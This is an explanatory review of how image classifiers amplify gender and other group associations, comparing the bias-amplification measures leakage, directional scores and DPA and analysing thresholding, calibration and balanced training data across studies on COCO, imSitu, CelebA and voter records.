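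There is less evidence since 2021 on the group-to-label direction, and it appears to conflict. On imSitu, Tokas and colleagues found slightly negative directional scores for all nine networks they trained on data with unequal gender ratios. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* reports amplification of 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points on the same dataset, for three classifiers built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. These classifiers predict only the activity, so they can't amplify from label to group. Amplification was 7.1 points for CLIP without further training and 8.7 points for the most accurate of the three, a network trained on CLIP's features.

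Much of the conflict may come from the baseline. The CLIP study measures leakage, which is how accurately a second model (the attacker) can guess the person's gender from the activity labels. It adds random errors to the true labels until they are as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions, then compares how much the predictions and the altered labels reveal about gender. Random errors weaken the association between gender and activity, so this baseline makes amplification easier to find.

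On the 80 painting pictures, the least accurate of the three classifiers made 25% errors but predicted painting for 30 women and 10 men, exactly as in the data, so its directional score is zero. An attacker who guesses "woman" for each predicted painter and "man" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. With a quarter of the true labels flipped at random, the same strategy is right only 62.5% of the time. Leakage with this adjustment therefore shows 12.5 points of amplification, even though the classifier reproduced the association in the data. The CLIP classifiers got the activity right between 31% and 44% of the time, so the adjustment must have been large. Both measures may be correct about imSitu, because the predictions can be about as gendered as the true labels, or a little less, and still be far more gendered than true labels with random errors added.

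### Averages that cancel

Large effects of opposite sign can also cancel out in the average over all labels. In the COCO experiment, the group-to-label score was 0.0148 ± 0.0012 for hot dogs and −0.0144 ± 0.0020 for sports balls. Neither interval is near zero, but together the two scores add almost nothing to the mean.

Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, used pictures of handwritten digits, with white corner pixels as labels, to show that opposite shifts can cancel out in the 2017 score. One of their networks scored about zero, although one label had shifted by 0.61 and another by −0.60. They propose averaging the sizes of the shifts and ignoring the signs. Tokas and colleagues object that the resulting score can't distinguish amplification from dampening. It therefore can't show whether classifiers amplify correlations. Wang and Russakovsky had suggested reporting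 each pair of a group and a label separately, which keeps all the information but makes models harder to compare.

A negative score is also not obviously good. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang give the example of typing in imSitu, where women are 52% of the people shown. A model that weakens this association recognises too few women as typing, which may reinforce a stereotype about who works with computers.

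### Training the same network again

The same network, trained twice, can reach the same accuracy both times but amplify correlations by different amounts because its mistakes are distributed differently. Each run starts from partly random settings and uses the images in a random order, and training rewards correct answers regardless of which group the errors fall on. Statisticians call the existence of different but equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

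Wang and Russakovsky tested the importance of the direction of amplification on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone has a big nose and whether someone is young. In CelebA's labels, men are more often marked as having big noses, and women are more often marked as young. The classifiers did not predict gender, so only group-to-label amplification was possible.

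They compared three architectures, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, training each five times. The architectures ranked consistently on average precision, a measure of accuracy, but their intervals overlapped on both amplification and the difference in false-positive rates between women and men. Someone who trained each network only once could easily have mistaken chance variation for evidence that one architecture was fairer than another.

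They then varied how much the pictures that fit the association (young women and older men, for example) outnumbered those that don't. This changed amplification by more than it varied between runs. So the measure is useful despite its noise, but it requires repeated training. On these two tasks, the effect of the data's composition was easier to detect than the effect of choosing among three networks.

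Fairness research at the time often reported results without error bars, which readers need to judge such differences. Wang and Russakovsky searched for papers published since 2015 at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and FAccT, and took the first 25 results from each. Error bars made sense for 48 of these papers, and 25 of the 48 reported at least one fairness result without them.

Repeated training captures only part of the uncertainty, since every run is tested on the same images. If the few keyboard pictures in a test set are unusual, all five runs will give similarly misleading results. Wang and Russakovsky recommend resampling the test images or changing the split between training and test data, even for models that give the same result every time.

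## Does amplification come from turning scores into decisions?

Suppose 100 pictures show someone cooking, and 67 of the cooks are women. If nothing in the pictures helps to tell men from women, a well-calibrated classifier gives each one a score of 0.67 for "woman". The scores add up to 67, the correct number of women. But 0.67 is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the classifier labels all 100 cooks as women. The association grows from 67% to 100% only when the threshold turns scores into yes-or-no answers.

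Nearly all the results so far come from hard predictions, so turning scores into decisions could cause some or even all of the amplification. This could happen in two ways. The scores could be wrong, for instance too high for "man" throughout, so that a threshold of 0.5 gives "man" too often. Or the scores could be right, and amplification could come from always choosing the more likely answer, as with the blurred cooks.

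### Resetting the threshold for "man"

Men made up 75.6% of the 2017 COCO model's predictions, against 71.2% of the data. Wang and Russakovsky removed this surplus without retraining the model, which cut its mean amplification score from 0.040 to 0.001. They ranked a separate set of validation images by their score for "man" and set the threshold so that the share of images above it matched the share of men in the data.

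Much of this drop may come from a quirk of the 2017 measure rather than from the threshold. The measure treats 86.6% of COCO's objects as associated with men. If a model's predictions raise the share of men by 4.4 percentage points for every object, the score rises by 0.044 for the objects associated with men and falls by 0.044 for the rest, so the mean rises by 0.032. Predicting "man" too often, whatever else is in the picture, could therefore account for four fifths of the original 0.040. A model that did this would misgender many women, but it wouldn't have strengthened the link between men and any particular object.

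The experiment also doesn't show why the predictor chose "man" too often. Wang and Russakovsky call the adjusted predictor well calibrated, but they mean only that it predicts the right share of men overall. The original scores may have been too high, or they may have been correct and the default threshold turned a 71% majority into a 76% majority.

### Why the likeliest answer exaggerates a majority

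Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a set of pictures of female healthcare workers that contain no clue to whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. Nurses are twice as common as doctors, so the most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse. It is right two times out of three but never predicts "doctor". If every picture clearly showed the woman's job, the most accurate classifier would predict the right number of each. Most real pictures are somewhere in between, and Leino and colleagues worked out how much the majority's share grows in the predictions for such pictures.

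Let p be the share of pictures that show painting, and let x be a single number that sums up the visual evidence for painting in a picture. Among pictures without painting, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among pictures with painting, the curve has the same shape but its mean is D, so D is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. At D = 0 the pictures contain no evidence, and at D = 3 the two curves barely overlap. With several independent features, D becomes the Mahalanobis distance, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. To calculate this distance, one divides the difference between the class means of each feature by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

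The most accurate rule predicts painting whenever painting is the likelier answer. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of painting are

log(p / (1 − p)) + D·x − D²/2

The first term depends only on how common painting is, and the others on the evidence in the picture. The sum is positive, and the score therefore above 0.5, when

x > D/2 + β, where β = −(1/D) × log(p / (1 − p))

If the classes are equally common, β is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two means. If painting is more common, β is negative, so the classifier predicts painting on weaker evidence. Dividing by D makes this shift larger when the pictures are less clear.

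Now write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The rule recognises painting in a share 1 − Φ(β − D/2) of the pictures that show it, and wrongly predicts it in a share 1 − Φ(β + D/2) of the others. Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives the predicted rate of painting, and subtracting the true rate gives the excess:

p × [1 − Φ(β − D/2)] + (1 − p) × [1 − Φ(β + D/2)] − p

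This is Leino and colleagues' Proposition 1 with the terms rearranged. The excess is zero when p is one half, no matter how unclear the pictures are. Otherwise, it shrinks towards zero as D grows.

They compared the formula with results on four datasets of measurements and survey answers, not images. They chose these datasets because the data roughly fit the formula's assumptions. Putting their values of p and D into the formula gives the third column below.

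| Dataset | Share of the more common class, and D | Excess from the formula | Excess measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 78%, 0.86 | 16 points | 12 points |
| Diabetes | 66%, 1.15 | 9 points | 8 points |
| Breast cancer | 63%, 1.81 | 3 points | 2 points |
| Banknotes | 56%, 1.87 | 1 point | 4 points |

The formula roughly matches the two large values and underestimates the one for banknotes. The match on drug consumption is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because that classifier can't have been following the most accurate rule. Its accuracy was 75.6%, and always choosing the more common class would have given 78%.

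The formula could also explain COCO's surplus of men. If 71.2% of people are men, the scores are correct, and D is about 1.8, then by the formula the rule labels 75.6% of people as men and gets 84% of people's genders right. A moderately good gender predictor with correct scores would therefore produce the same surplus, so the 2017 model's scores need not have been wrong.

This explanation fits the cooking example less well. To raise women's share of the cooks from 67% to 84% through gender errors alone, D would have to be about 0.76, and the model would recognise the cook's gender only 70% of the time, barely better than the 67% it would get by calling every cook a woman. A predictor with correct scores and 90% accuracy would raise the share only to 68%. So unless the 2017 model was very poor at recognising gender, something else must have contributed to the 84%, such as wrong scores or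 errors about which pictures show cooking.

### The formula applied to women and men separately

Leino and colleagues' derivation doesn't involve demographic groups, but one can apply it to each group in turn. In the example of the 80 painting pictures, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting. Assume that the classifier can always tell a person's gender and that the visual evidence for painting is equally clear for both. Then p is 0.75 for women and 0.25 for men, and the most accurate rule gives these results:

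| D | Women predicted as painting | Men predicted as painting | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 98 points | 75% |
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 78 points | 78% |
| 2 | 79% | 21% | 57 points | 87% |
| 3 | 76% | 24% | 52 points | 94% |
| True rates | 75% | 25% | 50 points | |

When pictures are unclear, the classifier decides almost entirely by gender, predicting "painting" for women and "not painting" for men, but it adds almost nothing to the association when pictures are clear. At D = 1, the gap grows from 50 points to 78, even though every score is correct.

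The overall rate of painting is 50% in every row, because the surplus among women cancels the shortfall among men. A threshold correction like the one for COCO wouldn't help, since the classifier already predicts painting for the right number of people. That may be why Wang and Russakovsky's network still amplified from label to group even after they matched its overall rates this way.

The result depends on the classifier using the person's gender. If it used only the evidence for painting, it would apply the same cut-off to everyone. At D = 1 it would then predict painting for 60% of the women and 40% of the men, which is strong dampening. But its accuracy would fall from 78% to 69%, because gender is informative when the rest of the picture isn't. Training that rewards only accuracy therefore favours a classifier that amplifies.

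### What it would cost to match the true rates

Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, meaning that any change to the most accurate classifier's answers makes it less accurate. The loss of accuracy is small in the painting example. At D = 1, raising the threshold to 0.65 for women and lowering it to 0.35 for men returns the predicted rates to 75% and 25%, and reduces accuracy from 77.7% to 75.4%. At D = 3, restoring those rates reduces accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

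The loss of accuracy is small because only pictures with scores near the threshold change labels. If a picture of a woman has a score of 0.6, the new threshold changes its label from "painting" to "not painting", and the probability of an error rises from 40% to 60%. A picture with a score of 0.95 keeps its label.

However, the thresholds have to differ between women and men. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) shows more generally that the most accurate classifier under a limit on the gap between two groups' predicted rates uses a separate threshold for each group. Here, limiting the gap to 50 points is the same as banning amplification. The system then has to know each person's gender, and it gives different answers to a man and a woman who both score 0.6.

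Another way to avoid amplification is to assign labels at random according to the scores, so that a picture with a score of 0.9 gets the label 90% of the time. The expected number of predicted painters in each group is then the sum of that group's scores, which equals the true number of painters if the scores are right on average within that group, not just for women and men combined. A classifier that ignores gender can be well calibrated overall but score women too low and men too high, in which case random draws would weaken the association.

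Random draws reduce accuracy far more than moving the thresholds does, because they sometimes contradict clear evidence. The best large-scale comparison of the three rules uses voter records rather than images. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) studied a commercial file of American voters that gives each person a probability for each of five racial or ethnic categories and a single label, nearly always the most likely category. In North Carolina, they could check the labels against the race that 6.4 million voters had reported themselves.

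| Decision rule | Painting, D = 1 | Painting, D = 3 | Voters in North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer | 77.7% | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Answers matched to each group's or county's rates | 75.4% | 94.4% | 83.4% |
| Random draws | 68.9% | 91.8% | 77.6% |

For the voters, Dong and colleagues matched the rates that the probabilities imply for each county. Matching only the statewide totals reduces accuracy even less, to 84.1%. To do this, they chose all the labels together. For example, if two people each have a 50% probability of being Black, the method can label one of them Black and the other not.

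Assigning each voter to the most likely category gave a count of African Americans 28.2% lower than the count from voters' own statements, a shortfall of about 400,000 people. Dong and colleagues traced 16.3 percentage points of this to errors in the probabilities themselves, and the other 11.9 to choosing the most likely category. Labelling only the people with a probability of at least 80% made the undercount worse and left about a third of voters without a label.

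In the voter file, race is correlated with place, much as gender is correlated with painting. Choosing the most likely category made mostly white counties look whiter than they were. Dong and colleagues warn that matching only the statewide totals can polarise the counties further, because most of the additional voters classified as non-white are then in counties where non-white voters are already common. Matching the overall rate of 50% in the painting example has the same problem.

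They also proved that if the scores are calibrated, no category's share of the answers can exceed its true share by more than the average probability that the model gives to wrong answers. In the painting example at D = 1, this limit is 31 percentage points, and the actual excess among women is 14. More informative data lower the limit by reducing that average probability, even if the decision rule stays the same.

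### Amplification in the probabilities themselves

If the decision rule fully explained amplification, there would be no amplification in the scores, only in the hard predictions. Jia and colleagues tested this on imSitu with the same kind of conditional random field as in the 2017 study. For each verb, they added up the probability that the model gave to descriptions with a male agent across all test images, then divided this sum by the total for male and female agents. If two cooks have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 of being women, they count as 1.5 women instead of two.

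The researchers had expected little or no amplification in the summed probabilities, because training fits the model's probabilities to the data. Without regularization (a penalty on large weights), the probabilities that a fully converged conditional random field gives a description, such as "cooking, with a woman", add up to exactly the number of training pictures with that description. But on new images, the probabilities amplified the associations by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.097 for the hard predictions. The male share differed from its training value by more than 0.05 for 109 of the 212 verbs when calculated from the probabilities, and for 173 when calculated from the hard predictions.

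Jia and colleagues then corrected the probabilities with posterior regularization, which leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its output for the whole test set at once. Among all the sets of probabilities in which every verb has nearly the same male share as in the training data, the method finds the set closest to the model's own. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For each verb, the correction multiplies the odds that the person is a man rather than a woman by the same constant in every picture. If the model overestimates the share of men among coaches, the constant for coaching is below one, and odds of three to one might become two to one. The method requires the training ratios and the model's predictions, but not the correct labels of the test images.

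| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification in the probabilities | 0.032 | −0.005 |
| Mean amplification in the hard predictions | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 23.1% |

The correction removed the amplification from the probabilities but less than a third of it from the hard predictions, so the wrong probabilities explain only part of the effect. Jia and colleagues attribute the rest to the need to choose a single answer, as one would expect from Proposition 1. But some of the remaining 0.067 could come from wrong scores for individual pictures, because their method corrects only the average for each verb.

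### Can overconfidence explain it?

It is less clear why the probabilities were amplified. Jia and colleagues noticed that they became more extreme as the model overfitted, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training pictures that don't carry over to new ones. They suspect overfitting is a main cause of the amplification but leave the question open.

The correct score for each of the blurred cooks is 0.67, or odds of about two to one. An overconfident model might double the log-odds, which squares the odds to about four to one and raises the score to 0.80. The probabilities then add up to 80 women instead of 67, so they amplify the association, but the hard predictions are still 100 women. This simple kind of overconfidence moves the probabilities towards the hard predictions without changing the hard predictions.

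It could therefore explain the 0.032 but not the 0.097. The usual remedy is limited for the same reason. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) describes the standard approach to calibration as adjusting a network's probabilities after training, using a small held-out dataset, and notes that networks can be underconfident as well as overconfident. A common version, temperature scaling, divides all the log-odds by the same number. This never changes which answer has the highest score, so the hard predictions and any amplification in them stay the same. Posterior regularization did reduce amplification in the hard predictions because it shifts the odds towards one gender, which moves some pictures past the halfway point.

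This may be one reason why Hall and colleagues found only a weak relation between overconfidence and amplification in their controlled experiments, where they measured amplification in hard predictions.

### Networks whose hard predictions match the true rates

The argument about the most likely answer assumes that the answer a network scores highest is in fact the most likely one. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that this assumption often fails for networks trained until they make no mistakes on their training images. In one experiment, they divided small pictures into animals and objects but deliberately labeled 30% of the cats as objects. Most cats were still labeled as animals, so the most accurate rule would label every cat as an animal. The trained network labeled roughly 30% of new cats as objects. It behaved as if it were drawing labels at random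 in the same proportions as the training data, although it always chose the answer with the highest score.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, a much simpler method, helps to explain this. It gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If the closest match to a picture of a woman is usually another picture of a woman, and 75% of the women in the training set are painting, the classifier will predict painting for about 75% of women, though it will often be wrong about which ones. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a general version of this result for nearest-neighbour classifiers, under mild conditions, and conjectured that it also holds for networks that fit their training data perfectly. The conjecture covers only groups that the network could learn to recognise, which is the case for gender in most photographs of faces.

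Nakkiran and Bansal also tested the conjecture on CelebA, with a network that predicted whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive". The network was wrong about 20% of the time, but the share of faces it classified as attractive was close to the share annotators had labelled attractive, both for men and women and for people with and without heavy makeup. In terms of the directional measure, there was almost no group-to-label amplification, despite the many errors and even though the group was visible in the images.

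So choosing the highest score doesn't always amplify. But this exception doesn't cover networks that stop training early, before they fit every training image, or ensembles, which combine the votes of several networks. For example, if each of 100 networks independently has a 75% chance of labelling an unclear picture of a woman as painting, the majority vote will almost certainly be "painting", so the ensemble goes back to choosing the likeliest label. Combining networks usually makes predictions more accurate, and by this reasoning it should also make them amplify more.

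Classifiers don't always match the training rates on real images either. Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained classifiers on growing datasets in which the model itself had labelled most of the new pictures, so any amplification could build up. On a set of small pictures, half of which showed dogs, the share of predicted dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. On imSitu, they looked at activities in which 60% to 80% of the people shown were women, with an average of about 70%. The first model already predicted women 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds.

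Leino and colleagues' own experiment on CelebA fits neither account. They trained a different network, VGG16, to predict the same "attractive" label, and it was about as accurate as Nakkiran and Bansal's network. Since 50.4% of the faces have the label, Proposition 1 predicts almost no excess, and a network that reproduced the training proportions would have none. But VGG16 labeled faces attractive 7.7 percentage points too often, which Leino and colleagues attribute to how training weighs many weakly informative features.

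## Can a classifier amplify when its training data are balanced?

A classifier can amplify even when its training data are balanced, according to *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). The researchers discarded pictures from COCO and imSitu until each label appeared about equally often with women and with men, then trained a new classifier on the rest. They found as much amplification as before, even though balancing had left little correlation between the labels and gender to strengthen.

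Wang and colleagues could not use the 2017 measure because most of their classifiers never predict gender. They instead measured leakage, which is how accurately an attacker can guess a person's gender from the labels.

### Guessing gender from the labels

The idea of leakage comes from research on text. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained classifiers to recognise sentiment in texts where sentiment and the writer's race were unrelated. An attacker could still guess the race from a classifier's internal representation 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

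Wang and colleagues trained one attacker on the true labels and another on the classifier's outputs. Like the later CLIP study, they added random errors to the true labels to match the classifier's accuracy. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. Amplification is then

λ_M − λ_D(F1)

where λ_M is the attacker's accuracy on the classifier's outputs and λ_D(F1) is its accuracy on the degraded labels. Every attacker saw equal numbers of men and women, so blind guessing would be right half the time. Wang and colleagues point out that a better attacker might always exist, which makes each leakage figure a lower bound. The difference between two lower bounds could err in either direction, however.

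### What balancing changed

The table gives the attackers' accuracy for classifiers that did not predict gender. In the "2:1" datasets, for every label, neither gender appears more than twice as often as the other.

| Training data | Pictures | True labels | Degraded labels | Classifier's outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.93 points |
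| COCO, 2:1 | 15,473 | 56.8% | 54.7% | 64.5% | 9.73 points |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.37 points |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.47 points |
| imSitu, 2:1 | 19,149 | 68.2% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 19.72 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.63 points |

A conditional random field that also predicted gender, like the one from 2017, scored 12.85 points on the original COCO data and 21.85 on imSitu. By this measure, joint prediction adds only one to three points, although it had seemed an obvious possible cause of amplification after the first experiments.

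Balancing barely changes the totals, but it changes what they consist of. On the original COCO data, the classifier's outputs reveal gender only 2.7 points better than the true labels do. The other 7.2 points come from the random errors that Wang and colleagues added to the labels. After balancing, the true labels reveal so little about gender that random errors can hardly reduce it further, so almost all of the 10.37 points come from the gap between the outputs and the true labels. On imSitu, that gap grows from 8.7 points to 20.8. The earlier objection to leakage, that random errors make the baseline too easy to beat, therefore matters much less for the balanced data.

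Balancing did make the outputs less revealing. On COCO, the attacker's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 63.2%, more than a third of the way to chance, though on imSitu it fell by only two points. The amplification score doesn't reflect this improvement because the baseline fell by a similar amount.

A score on balanced data also can't be negative, except by chance. When the true labels carry no information about gender, an attacker that predicts gender from them performs at chance, and an attacker that uses the classifier's outputs can't do systematically worse.

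Neither dataset gave the results expected of perfectly balanced data. On COCO, removing a picture to balance one object can unbalance another, and the best ratio Wang and colleagues achieved was 1.08 to one. In imSitu each picture has a single verb, so balancing is easy and the attacker should score 50% from the verb alone. The reported 54.0% suggests that these measurements can be off by a few points, which is far less than 21.63.

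### Children in the kitchen

Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features cause the remaining amplification. Suppose men and women cook equally often in the training pictures, but unlabelled children are common in cooking scenes and appear more often with women. A classifier that uses children as a sign of cooking would predict cooking more often for women. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) give a similar example with hairnets in *Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable*, the first version of the paper later retitled *DPA*.

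The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers:

| | Pictures | With a child |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 40 |
| Women not cooking | 100 | 30 |
| Men not cooking | 100 | 10 |

Half of the 200 women and half of the 200 men are cooking. If the classifier can use only the presence of a child and predicts cooking whenever it sees one, it labels 260 of the 400 pictures correctly. It predicts cooking for 90 of the women (45%) and 50 of the men (25%). The predictions have a 20-point gap between the genders that was not in the data.

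Telling the classifier each person's gender would not remove the gap. In pictures with a child, 67% of the women and 80% of the men are cooking. In pictures without one, 36% of the women and 40% of the men are. So for both genders, the most likely answer is still "cooking" with a child and "not cooking" without one. But the correct scores add up to 100 cooks among the women and 100 among the men. As with the blurred cooks, the gap appears only when the classifier turns scores into yes-or-no answers.

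Wang and colleagues call this explanation likely but didn't test it by labelling the missing features. Their experiments with hidden people, which used the original, unbalanced data, provide some indirect evidence. Blacking out faces reduced amplification only from 9.93 to 9.29 points on COCO and from 20.47 to 19.78 on imSitu. A black box over the whole person reduced it to 5.29 on COCO and 10.08 on imSitu. About half of the amplification remained when only the surroundings were visible. The other half depended on the boxed area, which includes the body and clothes but also objects in the person's hands. Hiding that area also cut the imSitu classifier's F1 from 40.1 to 22.8, so this comparison is between classifiers of very different quality.

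If the same split holds on balanced data, features such as children could explain roughly half of the amplification. The rest would involve features of the person, like hair and clothing. These are also unlabelled, but they correlate so closely with gender that it is less obvious why a classifier would link them to cooking when women and men cook equally often in the data.

### Scores on one side, labels on the other

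The attacker for the dataset received yes-or-no labels, whereas the attacker for the classifier received its logits, the raw numbers that the network computes for each label before converting them into scores between 0 and 1. For an imSitu picture, the dataset's attacker received the name of one verb, and the classifier's attacker received a number for every verb.

An attacker can infer gender from a classifier's scores even when every prediction is correct. For example, a classifier might give women a score of 0.95 if they are cooking and 0.15 if they aren't, and give men 0.85 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5 it makes no mistakes, so on balanced data it predicts cooking equally often for women and men. But an attacker who sees the scores can tell every woman from every man, so leakage amplification would be 50 points.

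Real networks probably carry some information of this kind. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports how accurately gender can be predicted from the internal features of several object detectors. On one set of video frames, the accuracy was 80.6% for the original detector and 80.7% for a version trained on data balanced by gender and race. On a second dataset, it was 85.4% for both. Features useful for recognising objects evidently also carry information about gender, and balancing the training data did not remove it. Some of this information could reach the logits without changing which label the classifier chooses.

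Wang and colleagues checked that their results did not depend on the attacker's design. On the original COCO data, attackers with one, two or four layers predicted gender from the classifier's outputs with 68.8% to 71.0% accuracy. This rules out an unlucky choice of attacker, but they all took logits as input, so the check doesn't cover the difference in inputs.

Later critics of leakage have focused on other problems. Wang and Russakovsky object that it uses many labels at once, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible. Tokas and colleagues list four limitations, none of which concerns the inputs: leakage doesn't separate the two directions, its range depends on how one scores the attacker, it ignores how biased the data were to begin with, and it is sensitive to the attacker's design.

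A simple remedy would be to turn the classifier's outputs into hard predictions before the attacker sees them, so that they can be compared with the true labels, which have no scores. Without that comparison, the 10.37 and 21.63 points show that balanced training leaves a good deal of gender information in a classifier's raw outputs, but not how much more often it predicts cooking for women than for men.

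### Fewer pictures to learn from

Balancing removed 73% of the pictures from COCO and 40% from imSitu. The classifiers became less accurate, with F1 falling from 53.8 to 42.9 on COCO and from 40.1 to 33.9 on imSitu. A classifier trained on fewer pictures may rely more on loose associations with the surroundings, so balancing could have reduced amplification while the loss of pictures increased it. Training another classifier on an equally small random sample of the original data would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a control.

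Their 2:1 version of COCO keeps two thirds of the pictures, and the classifier's F1 is still 52.0. The true labels reveal much less than before (56.8% against 67.7%), yet amplification is 9.73 points. So on COCO, removing most of the association left amplification about the same, with little loss of accuracy. The loss of pictures can't be the main reason for that result, although it may have affected the result for the fully balanced version.

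The attackers were also trained on fewer pictures, which would make amplification look smaller. When Wang and colleagues trained an attacker on only a quarter of its usual data, its accuracy on the classifier's outputs fell by about two points.

### Why the directional measure returns zero

The 2021 directional measure can't settle the matter, because on balanced data it gives zero almost regardless of the predictions. In exactly balanced data,

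P(A = a, T = t) = P(A = a) × P(T = t)

for every pair. The measure's term y is 1 only if the left side is strictly larger, so it is 0 throughout, and the formula reduces to

BiasAmp→ = −(1 / (number of groups × number of labels)) × Σ Δ

From label to group, adding up Δ over all groups gives

Σₐ P(Â = a | T = t) − Σₐ P(A = a | T = t) = 1 − 1 = 0

because the shares of the groups must add up to one both in the predictions and in the data. A classifier could identify every cook as a woman and every driver as a man, and its score would still be zero.

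From group to label, the same cancellation happens if each picture has exactly one label, as with imSitu's verbs, but not if a picture can have several labels or none, as in COCO. The score is then the average of the labels' true rates minus their predicted rates. In the kitchen example, the classifier predicts cooking for 45% of the women and 25% of the men, when the true rate is 50% for both. If "cooking" is the only label that counts, the score is (0.05 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.15. A classifier that predicted cooking for 35% of both women and men would also score 0.15, although it treats them alike.

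Training data that are almost balanced cause a different problem, because a few pictures can decide whether the same predictions count as strong amplification or strong dampening. The classifier in the example would score about +0.10 if women were very slightly more likely than men to be cooking in the training set, and about −0.10 if men were slightly more likely.

### An attacker for each direction

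Tokas and colleagues designed Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA) to work on balanced data. Leakage changes what the attacker sees, from true labels to predicted ones, and always asks it to guess the true gender. DPA keeps the attacker's input fixed and changes what it has to guess. To measure group-to-label amplification, one attacker guesses the true label from the person's true group, and another guesses the predicted label from the true group. If Ψ_D and Ψ_M are measures of how well they do, then

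DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

For the other direction, both attackers see the true labels. One guesses the true group, and the other guesses the group the classifier predicted. As with leakage, random errors are first added to the true groups to make them as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions.

Dividing by the sum keeps the score between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to changes that start from a weak association. DPA is 0.043 if the attacker's accuracy rises from 55% to 60%, and 0.027 if it rises from 90% to 95%. Leakage amplification is five points in both cases. In a test on artificial data, the division also made the score much less dependent on the size of the attacker's network.

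But DPA measures how predictable the answers are, and answers can become predictable for reasons unrelated to gender. In the kitchen example, an attacker who knows a person's gender does best by always guessing that the classifier predicted "not cooking". This is right for 65% of people, while guessing the true labels from gender is right for 50%, so DPA is 0.13. The attacker is also right 65% of the time for the classifier that predicts cooking for 35% of women and 35% of men, so its DPA is 0.13 too. Scoring the attacker by the confidence it gives to the right answer helps only partly. With inverse cross-entropy, a common score of this kind, DPA is 0.052 for the classifier with the gender gap and 0.034 for the one without it.

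The same problem appears in one of the paper's own results, on COMPAS, a dataset about people who had been arrested. A model predicted each person's race and whether police would arrest them again within two years. In the data, 67% of those arrested again were African American, compared with 53% of the others. In the model's predictions of race, the figures were 58% and 60%, so the association was now small and in the opposite direction. The directional label-to-group score was −0.078, but DPA was +0.063.

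Tokas and colleagues defend the positive score by arguing that the model's errors, which affected 31% of people, make the negative score misleading. But when they add the same number of random errors to the true races, the share of African Americans falls from 60% to about 54%. The share in the model's predictions is 59%, which makes them easier to guess than the randomly altered races. The printed counts therefore suggest that DPA is positive because the model preserved the overall proportions of the two races, not because it linked race to rearrest.

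### Hiding the people in balanced pictures

For the first version of the paper, Tokas and colleagues trained VGG16 on 12 COCO objects, once with balanced data and once with data in which neither gender was twice as common as the other. They masked progressively more of each person and estimated how much of the gender prediction came from pixels outside the person. All scores in the table are for the label-to-group direction.

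| | Original | Part of the person hidden | Whole outline hidden | Box over the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: share from outside the person | 63% | 70% | 74% | 81% |
| Balanced: directional measure | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Balanced: DPA | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| Unbalanced: directional measure | 0.0029 | 0.0072 | 0.0108 | 0.0140 |
| Unbalanced: DPA | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |

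On balanced data, DPA rises as the network relies more on the surroundings, while the directional measure stays at zero, as the algebra requires. The experiment does demonstrate that DPA picks up something the older measure misses. The values are tiny, though, on a scale that ends at 1. They are also about a third of those for the unbalanced data, which fits badly with the claim that balancing makes no difference. (Wang and colleagues looked at classifiers that don't predict gender, so the two findings could both be right.)

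In the unbalanced rows, VGG16 still amplifies slightly with only 12 objects, so the smaller number of objects doesn't explain why the vision transformer in the revised paper dampened associations that VGG16 had amplified in 2021. The type of network may explain it, although the revised paper also allowed larger gender imbalances.

### Nine networks on imSitu

Tokas and colleagues' October 2025 revision of the paper compares nine networks trained on imSitu. On the unbalanced data, all nine had negative directional scores from group to label, but DPA was positive for some and negative for others. This disagreement is expected because ordinary errors lower the directional score, whereas DPA allows for them by adding errors to the true labels. DPA can also rise when a network predicts some verbs too often for everyone. Neither measure alone shows which of the nine networks made activities depend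 more on gender than they do in the data.

Their results on balanced imSitu conflict more directly with the earlier ones. They also calculated leakage amplification and found it was close to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues had found 21.63 points.

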